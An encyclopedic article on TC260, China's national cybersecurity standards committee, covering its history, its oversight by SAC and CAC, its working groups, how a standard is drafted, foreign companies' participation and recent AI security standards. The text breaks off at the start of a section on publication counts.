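# TC260, China's national cybersecurity standardization committee: history, structure and oversight

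## How TC260 began and where it sits in China's standards system

TC260 drafts China's national standards for cybersecurity, data security and, in recent years, the security of AI systems. Its full name is the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of the Standardization Administration of China. It dates from 2002 and was called the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee until 2024. By September 2025 it had published 405 national standards and was working on another 121, according to SESEC's *Report on TC260 Second Standards Week* (2025). SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, is a project that the European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and three European standards bodies use to follow Chinese standardization. The 405 standards cover areas including cryptography, authentication, security testing, communications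 and data protection. Six deal with AI, including the labelling of AI-generated content and the security of generative AI.

A technical standard is a written specification meant to make products or processes better, safer or compatible with one another. John Seaman of the French institute Ifri notes in *China and the New Geopolitics of Technical Standardization* (2020) that standards are in principle voluntary, while regulations come from state agencies and carry penalties. In China, however, some national standards are compulsory.

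A security standard can decide whether a company's software, hardware or AI services reach the Chinese market, and in what form. Naomi Wilson of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of more than 70 technology companies, testified about this to a US congressional commission in *A 'China Model?'* (2020). Wilson said Chinese regulators often use standards to put specific legal requirements into effect, most notably in security. Foreign companies that build to global specifications often have to modify their products before they can enter the market. Wilson also said the government often treats "recommended" standards as mandatory in practice. Wilson represented an interested party and didn't say how many such cases there were, but the testimony explains why foreign firms follow the committee that drafts the standards as closely as they follow a regulator.

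### What a national technical committee is

China has five tiers of standards. National standards are at the top, followed by sector standards, which ministries make, then local standards, industry association standards, and the standards that individual enterprises set for themselves. According to SESEC's *China Standardization* (2026), the national tier held more than 50,000 standards in early 2026, of which about 2,500 were mandatory. The national technical committees that maintained them, including TC260, numbered more than 1,330 and had over 62,000 members in total.

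A national technical committee is a group of experts with no legal personality. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the agency that oversees national standards, approves the committee's creation and assigns its field. The committee plans, drafts and reviews standards in that field but cannot issue them.

The Measures for the Administration of National Professional Standardisation Technical Committee govern these committees. SESEC's *Standardisation law*, a list of Chinese legislation, dates the Measures to 30 October 2020. *如何申报国家级 TC 委员* ("How to apply to become a national TC member"), a guide on the website of Shenzhen's market regulator, explains more plainly how people join a committee. The guide is based on material from a WeChat account and includes a warning that application notices take precedence, so it is better evidence of usual practice than of the law.

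According to the guide, a national committee has at least 25 members, with one chair and several vice-chairs. They are supposed to represent producers, traders, users, consumers and the public interest. A candidate must:

- work for an organization legally established in China, which has to consent to the candidacy;
- have at least five years' experience in the field and still be active in it;
- normally hold a professional title of associate senior rank or above, or an equivalent post;
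- sit on no more than a couple of committees, since nobody may belong to three or more at once.

Employers nominate candidates for membership, the committee's secretariat assesses the applications, and SAC approves the final list. A term usually lasts five years. Members vote on drafts and are also meant to supervise the chair, the secretariat and the committee's spending. Their employers must give them time and money for the work, which favours large companies and state institutes over small firms.

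A 2026 composition plan for TC622, a new committee on mechanical energy storage, shows what SAC approves besides the names. It sets the committee's number, scope and 52 members, and gives the secretariat to a research institute of China Southern Power Grid, a state-owned grid company that also supplies the chair. Guangdong province's market regulator handles routine administration, and the China Electricity Council gives professional guidance. The plan also names the international committee in the same field. Every national committee thus has a host and one or more supervising bodies besides SAC, which differ by field. TC260's host is an institute of the industry ministry, and the internet regulator coordinates its work.

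### The agencies around the committee

SAC is the standardization department of the State Council, China's cabinet. Under Article 5 of the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*, as revised in 2017 and in force since 1 January 2018, that department manages national standardization as a whole, while each ministry runs standardization in its own sector, according to SESEC's translation.

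SAC has changed parent agencies once since TC260 was founded. Seaman records that it belonged to the General Administration of Quality Supervision, Inspection and Quarantine until March 2018, when a government reorganization placed it under the new State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), a ministry-level body also responsible for quality control and market supervision. SAMR and SAC now sign announcements jointly, for example the one approving 508 recommended standards on 2 July 2026.

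The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is the main regulator of the technology industry and writes rules that often call for new standards. One of its institutes, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), houses TC260's secretariat. This arrangement is common in the Chinese system, where Seaman found that research institutes attached to ministries do much of the drafting. CESI also certifies products and organizations against the kind of standards it helps write, and Wilson singled out this double role.

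The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, coordinates TC260's work, and a CAC deputy head chairs the committee. The general rules on technical committees give the formal powers to SAC and a supporting role to whichever ministry is responsible for the field, so neither arrangement follows from them.

### GB, GB/T and who approves them

Mandatory Chinese national standards carry the prefix GB, short for *guobiao* ("national standard"), and recommended ones carry GB/T, where the T stands for *tuijian* ("recommended"). A serial number and the year of issue follow the prefix. SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists both kinds. The mandatory GB 46864-2025 sets technical requirements for wiping information from electronic products. The recommended GB/T 47020-2026 gives a data format for a software bill of materials, the inventory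 of components inside a program.

The two kinds take different routes to approval. The current rules, SAMR's *Administrative Measures for National Standards (2022)* in SESEC's translation, have been in force since 1 March 2023.

| Stage | Recommended standard (GB/T) | Mandatory standard (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies for the project | The technical committee, once the responsible ministry or industry association has reviewed the proposal | The responsible ministry |
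| Who approves the project | SAC | SAC |
| Who drafts, collects comments and reviews | The technical committee, on SAC's authority | The ministry, which may give drafting and technical review to a committee |
| Who approves the final text | SAC | The State Council, or a body it authorizes |
| Legal effect | The state encourages adoption, for instance in government procurement | Nobody may make, sell, import or provide products or services that fail to comply |

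A committee such as TC260 has its strongest formal role in recommended standards. It can receive ideas for standards from companies, agencies or private citizens, assess them if SAC asks it to, organize the drafting and run the technical review. On mandatory (GB) standards it works for a ministry, because SAMR's separate 2020 measures on mandatory standards (*强制性国家标准管理办法*) require each one to have an identified government department to supervise it. That department must be able to punish violations under an existing law or regulation, which a committee of experts cannot do.

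Before drafting starts, SAC has a specialist review body assess the proposed project, asks the public for comments and decides whether to go ahead. It can later change or cancel the project. When the draft is finished, a review body checks the procedure, the technical content, the handling of serious objections and the fit with existing law before SAC approves and numbers the text. SAC also decides what a published standard means, and its interpretations carry the same force as the standard. At least every five years or so, committees recommend whether a standard should be kept, revised or withdrawn.

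Two recent documents show these powers in use. In a 2025 notice, SAC told technical committees to check whether each recommended standard they draft would harm competition, for example through hidden limits on market entry or effects on production costs. Committees must file the results on a form, and SAC returns any draft submitted without it. In a 2026 order, SAC started work on 29 mandatory standards, the first of them on basic security requirements for applications of AI agents. SAC told ministries and the technical committees concerned to organize the drafting, seek opinions widely and keep to the timetable.

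Under the rules, TC260 drafts standards and SAC decides on them, but it is less clear how much influence each has in practice. SAC oversees more than a thousand committees in fields from agriculture to aerospace, so its reviewers are unlikely to know each subject as well as the drafters. SESEC describes the whole system as strongly government-controlled and cites cybersecurity as a sector where the state's role is especially strong. In such a sector, the balance of influence depends heavily on which part of the government has the closest ties to the committee.

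### The founding in 2002 and the tie to SC 27

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) dates the founding to 15 April 2002 in its database entry *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (TC260)*. The entry links the committee to SAC but doesn't mention a predecessor or first chair.

China had joined the World Trade Organization the year before. Wilson told the commission that accession obliged China to review its many domestic standards and either adopt international ones or bring its own into line with them. The first committee worked under measures on national standards that dated from August 1990 and stayed in force until 2023. In a white paper on foreign participation, the American National Standards Institute (2008) reported that foreign parties had until recently been able to vote on some Chinese committees and only observe on others, while the rest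 were closed to them, with no clear general policy behind the differences.

When TC260 began, its international counterpart, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (SC 27), was already well established. The subcommittee dates from 1989. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run it jointly, and Germany's standards institute, DIN, provides its secretariat. ISO defines its field as the protection of information and of information and communications technology. This includes security management, cryptography, identity management, biometrics, privacy and the criteria for security evaluation. TC260 covers a similar set of subjects.

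China has been a participating member of SC 27 since 2004, two years after TC260's founding. Participating members vote on drafts and are expected to contribute to the work, while observers mainly receive documents. Countries take part in such bodies through a national "mirror committee" that covers the same subjects, and TC260 is China's for SC 27. At the end of 2016, 635 of China's 1,278 national committees, subcommittees and working groups had a counterpart in ISO or a similar organization, according to the Chinese presentation *Foreign-funded Enterprises Participate in The Work of China Standardization*.

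A mirror committee follows the work of an international standards body, reports on it to interested parties at home, and supplies the body with experts and proposals. SESEC's *Understand China's Administrative Measures* (2025), a guide to the rules on adopting international standards, includes the duty to follow and report on this work. SAC and the ministries then organize studies of whether an international standard suits Chinese conditions, and technical committees test its requirements and methods where they see a need.

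SESEC reported that by September 2025 TC260 had adopted more than 60 international standards, which made up just over 15% of the standards it had published. They cover subjects such as public key infrastructure, intrusion detection and security management. Wilson cited an estimate that about a third of all Chinese national standards derive from international ones. If the two figures count adoption in the same way, TC260's share is about half that of Chinese national standards overall.

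More than 200 Chinese experts have also taken part in international standards work, and over 30 Chinese proposals have been accepted. Several concern encryption algorithms developed in China, including SM2, SM9 and ZUC. In testimony, Wilson cited ZUC as an example of the Chinese-approved encryption that China wrote into its own versions of international standards, forcing foreign companies to adapt their products. International acceptance partly addresses that complaint by opening an algorithm to review by foreign specialists, but companies whose products use a different algorithm still face the cost of adapting them.

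## The 2016 reorganization under the Cyberspace Administration

TC260's second committee held its first meeting in Beijing on 14 January 2016. Wang Xiujun, a vice minister of CAC, chaired it, and Gao Lin, vice president of CESI, served as secretary general. The committee had 81 members, up from 48 in the first. Companies held more of the seats than before, and four foreign companies became full members for the first time, according to *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation* by the United States Information Technology Office (USITO), which represents American technology companies in Beijing.

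The seven vice-chairs were officials of director-general rank from seven agencies:

| Agency | What it does |
|---|---|
| CAC | Regulates the internet and coordinates cybersecurity policy |
| MIIT | Regulates the telecommunications and technology industries |
| Ministry of Public Security | Runs the police and the classified protection scheme, which grades computer networks by the harm a breach would do |
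| China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) | Tests the security of IT products and systems |
| State Encryption Management Bureau | Regulates commercial encryption |
| Certification and Accreditation Administration | Supervises the bodies that certify products |
| State Secrecy Bureau | Protects state secrets, including those on classified networks |

Some of the organizations that lead TC260 also test products. In a 2017 white paper, CNITSEC described its service for assessing whether IT products are original and independently developed. USITO's *CAC Tightens Cybersecurity Management of Cloud Services for Party & Government Departments* lists CNITSEC and CESI among four accredited testers in a CAC-led security review of cloud services for government use.

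USITO compares the size and corporate membership of the two committees, not their leadership. But CAC was created only in the 2010s, so it cannot have led the first committee from the start.

The heads of CAC and of the quality inspection agency, then SAC's parent, both spoke at the January meeting. Zhi Shuping of the quality inspection agency told the committee to plan standards that would complement China's cybersecurity laws and to get more Chinese standards adopted abroad. He also told it to speed up work on critical infrastructure, security reviews, online identity, industrial systems, big data and privacy. A call for proposals on 26 February, which USITO's *TC260 Seeks Cybersecurity National Standards Proposals* (2016) summarizes, covered much the same subjects and added cloud services and smart cities. On 21 December the committee released seven drafts for public comment, including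 a specification on personal information security.

### The "Several Opinions" of August 2016

The written policy came seven months after the meeting. On 12 August 2016, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (CAC's Communist Party name) issued *Several Opinions on Strengthening National Network Security Standardization* with the quality inspection agency and SAC. The document has 19 articles in seven parts and aims for a "unified and authoritative" national system of cybersecurity standards.

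The three agencies had a practical reason to want one system. In a companion document the next year, *“十三五”信息化标准工作指南* ("Guide to Informatization Standards Work for the 13th Five-Year Plan"), they wrote that nobody coordinated China's standards for information technology in general at national level, which led to inconsistent standards, duplication, and agencies straying into each other's fields. Gao Lin gave a similar reason for the Opinions, telling reporters that unified national standards would reduce the burden on companies. Beijing Review's *China Issues Regulation to Tighten Cyber Security* (2016) reported the remark but wrongly called Gao the secretary general of SAC.

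Under the Opinions, the government would introduce mandatory national standards for critical infrastructure and classified networks. It would also write standards into the criteria for evaluating major cybersecurity projects and share information about standards between those projects. It would apply international standards only where they suited Chinese conditions.

For ministries that had written their own security standards, the reorganization mainly affected national standards. The Standardization Law, as revised in 2017, still let them issue sector standards. Several of these agencies also received a vice-chair on the second committee, which gave them a say in the national standards that would take precedence over their own.

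The Opinions did not give TC260 SAC's most important power, although the law firm Mayer Brown summarized them as making TC260 "solely responsible for the review, approval, and release of national cybersecurity standards". SAMR and SAC have published national cybersecurity standards since then. Both are named as publishers on the cover of *Information security technology—Evaluation requirement for classified protection of cybersecurity* (2019). They also issued *Information security technology -- Controllability evaluation index for security of information technology products* (2018), which TC260 "proposed and managed", according to its foreword. The current approval rules also suggest that TC260 does not have sole responsibility.

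The most likely explanation is that the Opinions made TC260 the single channel for national cybersecurity standards. After reviewing a draft, a committee submits it for approval, a step called *baopi* that is easily confused with the approval itself. On this reading, other committees and ministries could no longer submit national cybersecurity standards to SAC without going through TC260, which would be a real gain for TC260 even though SAC still gave final approval.

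### What SAC decides and what CAC decides

TC260 has since answered to two agencies with different kinds of power. SAC has the formal say over projects, finished standards and membership.

CAC supplies the chair and sets priorities. Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of CAC, was chair in December 2024, and SESEC still listed Wang in that post in April 2025. In a December 2024 speech summarized by SESEC (2024), Wang told the committee to speed up standards for the boundaries of critical infrastructure, grading data by sensitivity and labelling AI-generated content.

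CAC also writes many of the rules that create a need for standards. For example, its rules on sending data abroad set security requirements, and at the same December meeting TC260's members discussed a proposed standard with guidelines for meeting them. CAC had written the rules and also chaired the committee that would draft the guidelines. SAC could refuse the project or send back the text, but CAC had asked for the work and knew the subject better.

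Outside observers describe this arrangement in several ways:

- SESEC put TC260 under the leadership of CAC, SAC and MIIT together.
- The lawyers Stratford and Luo, writing in December 2016, called it "jointly supervised" by SAC and CAC.
- Wilson listed it under SAMR and SAC alone.
- Telecompaper's *China cybersecurity body welcomes foreigh tech companies* (2016) called CAC the regulator to which TC260 reports.

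These accounts differ mostly because they describe different kinds of authority. Describing TC260 as an SAC committee that CAC coordinates follows the formal procedure, in which SAC comes first. CAC comes first in choosing the subjects. MIIT is included because it is CESI's parent ministry.

If SAC and CAC disagreed about policy, CAC would probably prevail. SAC is part of a larger agency, while CAC is also the office of the Party's top body on internet policy, which Xi Jinping heads. The three agencies issued their 2017 guide with that body's consent. SAC has a stronger position on procedure because it can withhold approval.

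### How four American companies joined

The four foreign members were Microsoft, Cisco, Intel and IBM. Their names became widely known in August 2016, when the Wall Street Journal reported that they could now help draft standards instead of only observing. Microsoft and Cisco confirmed their membership. By then each of the committee's seven working groups had met at least once, according to Telecompaper.

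European companies wanted the same access. On 20 January, six days after the committee's first meeting, representatives of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China told TC260's deputy secretary-general, Liu Xiangang, that they were willing to take part. The European Chamber's *Meeting with National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee (TC260)* (2016) records an agreement to improve cooperation but no offer of seats.

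The opening followed a dispute over rules China had circulated for technology used by its banks. Foreign suppliers might have had to hand over source code (the human-readable text of a program), submit to invasive audits and build back doors into their products. By 2019, 75 percent of the technology that banks used would have had to be "secure and controllable", according to a New York Times report cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Do About China's New Cybersecurity Regulations*. China suspended the rules after foreign objections. It also changed its new security and counterterrorism laws, dropping a requirement to hand over encryption code, and in July 2016 it took the unusual step of putting the draft Cybersecurity Law out for a second round of comment.

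Adam Segal, who directed the Council's programme on digital policy, attributed the change to worries that using security standards to shut out Western companies would eventually hurt China's own competitiveness, according to SC Magazine's *China allows foreign tech firms to participate in creating cybersecurity standards*. Bruce McConnell of the EastWest Institute, a think tank, called the companies' early involvement promising but thought it too soon to speak of a major shift.

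The four Americans made up about 5 percent of the 81 members, and most of the others were Chinese officials or representatives of Chinese technology companies. The Americans could see drafts early and argue about them, but could not block a standard by themselves.

### The "secure and controllable" drafts

TC260 also had to define "secure and controllable". In 2016, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, complained that the term had no clear definition, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US tech companies try to fight China’s new cyber security rules*. Segal told SC Magazine that people generally used it to mean Chinese intellectual property.

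In late 2016 the committee circulated draft standards for rating processors, operating systems and office software. Evaluators would grade a product on how transparent its technology was to the authorities, how it stored and processed data, and how well its supply chain could withstand economic and political changes. Suppliers would have to provide source code and design details so that the authorities could look for flaws and back doors.

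TC260 published a log of the comments it had received, with its response to each. The log, described in the Wall Street Journal's *Microsoft, Intel, IBM Push Back on China* (2016), included comments from dozens of Chinese companies, agencies and experts, as well as Microsoft, Intel and IBM.

Microsoft argued that handing over source code proves only that the code exists. It proposed instead that officials inspect code at its new "Transparency Center" in Beijing. The committee's staff marked the comment "not accepted" and did not change the wording. Microsoft and Intel also questioned a criterion that favoured products whose development and delivery could not be disrupted by "politics". Staff marked that complaint "partially accepted", but the criterion remained in the next draft. IBM argued that data centres for purely commercial cloud services need not be in China, and staff replied that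 many sectors affect social stability and the public interest.

Chinese authorities justified the drafts as protection against spying tools hidden in foreign software. They often cited claims by Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, that the National Security Agency had built back doors into American products sold abroad. That is a serious reason to want to inspect code. The supply criterion also has a plausible security purpose, since a foreign government could cut off deliveries or updates.

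The log also contains evidence of a commercial motive. Guo Qiquan, chief engineer of the Ministry of Public Security's network security bureau, wrote that the real trend was a shift to domestic production. "But it can't be written that way", Guo added, so people called it "independent and controllable". Staff marked the suggestion "approved". Weeks earlier, a CAC spokesman had said that foreigners who expected the Cybersecurity Law to favour domestic firms had misunderstood it. One comment doesn't establish the whole committee's aim, but Guo was a senior official in a ministry that held a vice-chair.

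Some press coverage conflated the draft standards with the Cybersecurity Law. Parmar (2016), in *Tech Giants Push Back Against China’s New Cyber Security Bill*, reported that the bill itself required companies to share source code. The Journal reported that the detailed disclosure demands were in TC260's standards, which were meant to support the law when it took effect in June 2017. The difference matters because the standards, unlike the law, were only recommended.

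European companies doubted that the standards would stay voluntary. In November, BusinessEurope (2016) and other business associations urged China to keep the standards for its new law within its World Trade Organization commitments. In its *Submission of Comments to TC260 on Secure & Controllable Standards* (2016), dated 20 December, the European Chamber asked whether state-owned enterprises and operators of critical infrastructure would in effect have to follow the standards, and whether the standards would be extended to more product types. It also wanted TC260 to delete the source code and data localization requirements and clarify the national rules on encryption.

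SAC published the finished series on 17 September 2018 as GB/T 36630, a recommended standard. Its five parts cover general principles, processors, operating systems, office suites and general-purpose computers. The last of these was an addition to the three products on which the Chamber had commented. The parts on operating systems and office suites took effect on 1 April 2019.

The operating system standard has eight indicators. The first is the transparency of a product's design and implementation. The others are:

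- whether the product can be reproduced from its materials;
- the supplier's ability to develop the key technologies;
- security and fit with the surrounding hardware and software;
- continuity of supply;
- support from the supply chain;
- support services;
- proper handling of data.

The ideas the companies had objected to in 2016 therefore survived, at least in general form. The standard also does not include a full evaluation of an operating system's functions and security performance, so a product could in principle resist attacks well and still get a poor rating because its maker discloses little or depends on foreign suppliers.

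The foreword names ten organizations that drafted the text, none of them foreign. They include CESI and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as well as Chinese software companies such as Puhua Basic Software. Foreign members of TC260 could comment on the standard that their Chinese competitors helped write.

The Chamber got a mixed answer on whether the standard would be binding. The text is voluntary, but its introduction cites both the Cybersecurity Law and the trial measures for security reviews of network products and services, so reviewers had a ready-made set of criteria. A month before publication, Sacks (2018) warned in *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* that officials could use cybersecurity standards to press companies for source code during product reviews, even where the text did not require it. Sacks, then at the Center for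 Strategic and International Studies in Washington, added that regulators might consider a Chinese supplier more "controllable" simply because it was local. In October 2025 a commercial seller of Chinese standards still listed the operating system standard as valid.

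## The secretariat, the working groups and the drafting of a standard

CESI, the institute that houses TC260's secretariat, has shared senior staff with the committee. In September 2025 Yang Xudong was both secretary-general of TC260 and president of CESI, SESEC reported from that month's Standards Week, the twice-yearly meeting of the committee and its working groups. Gao Lin held senior posts at both TC260 and CESI in 2016. By June 2024 a Gao Lin, apparently the same person, headed CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 Cybersecurity Standard Week in 2024*.

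### What CESI does

The secretariat is TC260's only permanent body and handles its routine work. For every drafting project, it keeps track of who is taking part, who does what, and how the draft performed when companies tried it out. It sends a representative to each project's first meeting and interprets the committee's drafting rules. It also publishes research, including five technical reports released in March 2026 on AI agents, smart driving, AI in industrial robots, 6G, and satellite networks, according to the agenda SESEC published.

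The secretariat can also issue guidance before a national standard exists. In November 2025 CAC proposed a security label for internet-connected products, starting with home cameras. In March 2026 the secretariat published a draft practice guide with security requirements to be used as the basis for testing these cameras. Within weeks, a working group was considering a proposal to base a national standard on the guide, as SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes, so the secretariat had already settled much of what the group would discuss.

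CESI's experts draft standards too. *GBT22080 2016*, the national standard for information security management systems, lists the institute first among its drafters. At the March 2026 meeting, Guo Nan, a CESI vice president, explained the new mandatory standard on wiping data from electronic products.

CESI also tests and certifies outside TC260's field. When it became a partner of the OpenChain Project, which writes standards for managing open-source software, one of CESI's directors promised to certify companies and help develop the next versions of the standards. Neither the profile of CESI by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organization, nor the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *China Electronics Standardization Institute* names the TC260 standards that CESI certifies against. The clearest link between its testing and certification work and the committee's field is its accreditation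 to test cloud services for government use.

These roles give CESI a conflict of interest. A company that objects to a CESI draft has to do so in a committee that CESI administers, under rules that CESI interprets, and may later pay CESI to test its product. A practical argument for the arrangement is that people who test products know which requirements a laboratory can measure. CESI also doesn't control the outcome alone, because SAC approves the final text and other organizations lead many of the drafts.

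Some of those other organizations have the same double role. The China Communications Standards Association (CCSA, 2025) reported that a state centre for cybersecurity review and certification led the drafting of GB/T 46068-2025, which sets requirements for certifying companies that send personal information abroad. TC260's drafting rules expressly allow assessment bodies to take part.

### The working groups

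TC260 had nine working groups in September 2025:

| Group | Field |
|---|---|
| WG1 | The overall system of cybersecurity standards, and coordination |
| WG2 | Confidentiality, including the protection of classified systems |
| WG3 | Cryptography |
| WG4 | Identification, authentication and authorization |
| WG5 | Security evaluation, for example of chips, operating systems and industrial control systems |
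| WG6 | Communication security, including 6G, satellite internet and the internet of things |
| WG7 | Management of cybersecurity |
| WG8 | Data security and the protection of personal information |
| SWG-ETS | Emerging technologies |

Seven of the working groups, WG3 to WG8 and SWG-ETS, met at the Standards Weeks in Haikou in December 2024 and in Kunming in September 2025. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 2nd Standardization Week 2025 Held in Kunming* lists the seven but does not explain why WG1 and WG2 were missing. WG2 was probably absent for secrecy, since it writes standards for classified systems and foreign guests were present. WG1's name suggests an internal planning role, but there is little public information about its work.

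The line-up in the table dates from 2024, when TC260 moved the work of its special working group for big data standards to the new WG8, which also covers personal information. At the same time, it set up SWG-ETS for AI, quantum computing, blockchain and cloud computing. The division between groups wasn't strict, and in June 2024 both WG5 and SWG-ETS were discussing quantum technology.

WG8 soon had so many standards that it sorted them into three levels to help companies navigate them. The "basic" level contains standards that directly support legal obligations, and the "advanced" and "excellent" levels contain standards with requirements beyond this minimum.

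TC260 changed its structure again in the spring of 2026 by creating WG9, a working group for AI security. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the group, which had 89 member organizations by April. At its first meeting, WG9 took up eight proposals for new standards and five standards already in development. SWG-ETS still exists and met in the same week, but WG9 now handles AI drafts, so the older group has presumably lost much of its AI work.

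The committee also set up a study group, SG1, to follow international cybersecurity standards, compare them with Chinese ones and help prepare Chinese proposals. Lin Ning, a senior expert at CESI, chairs SG1.

TC260 has held Standards Weeks since 2017. Officials from CAC and SAMR gave the main speeches at an early one in Qingdao, according to USITO's *TC260 Internal Working Group Conference Held in Qingdao*, and both agencies still send speakers. More than 900 experts from over 300 organizations attended the one in Haikou, where the seven groups discussed nearly a hundred projects and proposals in about three days. That left little time for each, so much of the detailed work has to happen elsewhere.

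Kunming drew a similar number of Chinese participants and more than 30 international experts from SC 27 and SC 44, a newer subcommittee on consumer privacy. TC260 held its first standards week of 2026 in Zhuhai from 31 March to 3 April. It scheduled the second for Jinan in September, alongside the government's annual cybersecurity awareness week (Jin 2026, *2026年国家网络安全宣传周将于9月14日至20日开展*).

### From proposal to publication

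A standard usually begins as a proposal to a working group. The groups discuss what standards the next year will need at the autumn meeting. In Zhuhai, WG8 had 14 new proposals on its agenda. Two proposals on labelling network data had the same title but came from different organizations, marked "SG Hubei" and "CERT" (apparently a branch of the State Grid power company and the national computer emergency response team).

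Once SAC has approved a project, one organization leads the drafting. TC260's rules for this stage date from 2019, and SESEC (2019) published an English version. The leading organization has 30 days to call for participants, through TC260's website and by other means. Research institutes, manufacturers, users and assessment bodies can all apply, but they must already belong to one of TC260's working groups and must send technical staff who can stay with the project to the end.

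The participants agree on a plan and divide the work at a kick-off meeting, then meet at least once every two months. The leading organization sends out the draft, with the comments received so far, at least seven days before each meeting, and participants reply at least three days before it. They then discuss the comments at the meeting. The leading organization has to record how it dealt with each comment, stay in touch with the people who commented, and give the minutes to the working group.

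A participant loses its place if its delegates miss two meetings in a row or if it changes delegates more than three times. This rule excludes companies that join a project only to watch, but it is harder on a small firm with one suitable engineer than on a state institute with dozens. The rules set no comparable penalty for a leading organization that misses its deadlines.

The draft next goes to the working group and then to the public. TC260 told SESEC's observers in 2025 that every draft is open for public comment for 60 days. SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) listed standards for mobile signal jammers and for desktop cloud systems as still being drafted. On 26 August 2026, TC260 released both, along with five other drafts, for a 60-day comment period ending on 25 October, according to USITO (2026).

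After the call for comments, the participants test the standard in practice. This trial matters most for technical requirements that seem reasonable but that some devices can't meet. A report on the trial goes to the secretariat with the finished draft. The committee then reviews the text and submits it to SAC for approval and publication. TC260's published standards are free to read online.

### Two objections from foreign companies

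In Kunming, a representative of Siemens's Chinese subsidiary objected to a draft on the security of embedded operating systems, the software that runs inside machines and devices. The draft was a recommended standard, yet parts of it were stricter than GB 40050, the mandatory standard for critical network devices. It was meant to cover equipment ranging from the programmable controllers that run factory machinery to simple devices that collect data. Siemens argued that the less powerful devices might not be able to meet the draft's architectural requirements, and asked the drafters to reconsider them.

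The drafters accepted that GB 40050 was the baseline but said a recommended standard should aim for more complete security. They asked Siemens to name the clauses that caused problems and promised to study them. SESEC, whose staff attended the meeting, recorded no change to the text at that point.

Both sides had a reasonable argument. A voluntary standard that only repeats the mandatory minimum adds nothing. But if customers or regulators treat the voluntary standard as compulsory, makers of simple devices face a stricter requirement than the law sets, so Siemens had good reason to raise the matter before publication.

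Foreign companies got a clearer result on a standard for office devices such as printers. They objected mainly that the draft included what they called "political factors" and required compliance with GB/T 29829, a Chinese specification for the cryptographic hardware and software used in trusted computing. By June 2024 the drafters had removed both, and the secretariat said the text was at the approval stage. European companies in China told SESEC that the new version was acceptable.

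SESEC doesn't explain why the drafters removed the political factors this time, when the committee had kept a similar criterion in its "secure and controllable" drafts. The number of companies objecting may have helped. *Standards Setting in China* (Kamensky, 2020), a report for the US-China Business Council based on interviews with more than 30 companies, standards bodies and think tanks, found that a draft is hard to change once it exists, but that written comments can still work if a large part of an industry objects. In Kunming, SESEC recorded only Siemens as objecting.

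### How much access foreign companies have

The committee has grown since it first admitted foreign companies in 2016, but their share of the seats has hardly changed:

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members | 81 | 112 |
| Members from foreign companies | 4 | 5 |
| Foreign share | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Companies | Microsoft, Cisco, Intel, IBM | Intel, IBM, Amazon, Siemens, Schneider |

Intel and IBM appear in both years. The 2025 list drops Microsoft and Cisco and adds Amazon and two European companies, Siemens and Schneider. Neither SESEC nor USITO gives a reason, but with the usual five-year terms, the seats will have come up for renewal at least once in between. Microsoft still takes part in TC260's work through its Chinese subsidiary, which joined WG9 in 2026 along with those of Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm.

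The working groups are easier to join than the committee. They had over 800 member organizations in 2025, of which about 50 were foreign, including Philips and Infineon. The foreign share, roughly 6 percent, is not much higher than on the committee, but ten times as many foreign companies can take part in drafting. TC260 limited its 20 March 2026 call for WG9 members to companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies registered in China, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership*. This rule excludes foreign suppliers that sell to China only from abroad.

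Membership figures don't measure foreign companies' influence, which Kamensky's interviews suggest was limited. In early 2020 two of TC260's working groups admitted no foreign companies, and the cryptography group had only recently opened to them. No written policy kept them out, but companies that applied never got an answer. Kamensky doesn't name the two closed groups, but they were probably WG1 and WG2, since neither took part in Standards Week. Kamensky accepted that national security could justify closing a group on classified systems. Closing the cryptography group is harder to justify, because its standards affect ordinary commercial products.

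Most of Kamensky's other findings concern Chinese standards committees in general. Companies said that early drafting was often open only to invited experts. Some said that Chinese participants met separately to make the technical decisions, which the committee then simply confirmed. If that happened in TC260, a seat in a working group would carry much less influence than the membership lists suggest. In the Council's 2019 survey, 66 percent of member companies said they were treated worse than Chinese companies in standards setting, although only 23 percent called their treatment unfavourable and the rest called it "slightly below" equal. These views come from American companies with an interest in better access, and Kamensky also reported that access had improved in recent years.

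Short deadlines are a problem even for companies that take part in meetings. Multinationals told Kamensky that they often received papers too late to translate them and consult their offices abroad. Under TC260's rules, a participant that gets a draft seven days before a meeting must reply three days before it, which leaves four days to translate the text, find the right engineer and agree on a position.

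Companies also complained that they never learned what became of their comments, but TC260 has a better record than this general complaint suggests. It published its replies to comments in 2016, its 2019 rules require drafters to communicate with commenters, and Siemens got an immediate answer in Kunming.

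## New name, AI standards and legal force, 2024 to 2026

TC260 replaced "information security" with "cybersecurity" in its name in 2024. SESEC gives only the year, but the change probably came early, because SESEC's *China Approved 17 Cybersecurity Standard Projects* uses the new word in the committee's name when reporting a notice of 19 February 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee announced First Batch of National Cybersecurity* still uses the old name for an announcement of January 2026.

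The committee's remit seems to have stayed the same under its new name. TC260 was already working on new technologies and personal data: SESEC's list of its published standards includes one from 2022 on face recognition data and others from 2023 on blockchain and machine learning algorithms. It also remained China's counterpart to SC 27. However, most of its standards numbered 2023 have titles beginning with "Information security technology", while nearly all later titles begin with "Cybersecurity technology" or "Data security technology". WG8 and SWG-ETS date from the same year as the new name, but they largely regrouped existing work.

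### How much TC260 publishes

SESEC has reported three counts since the renaming:

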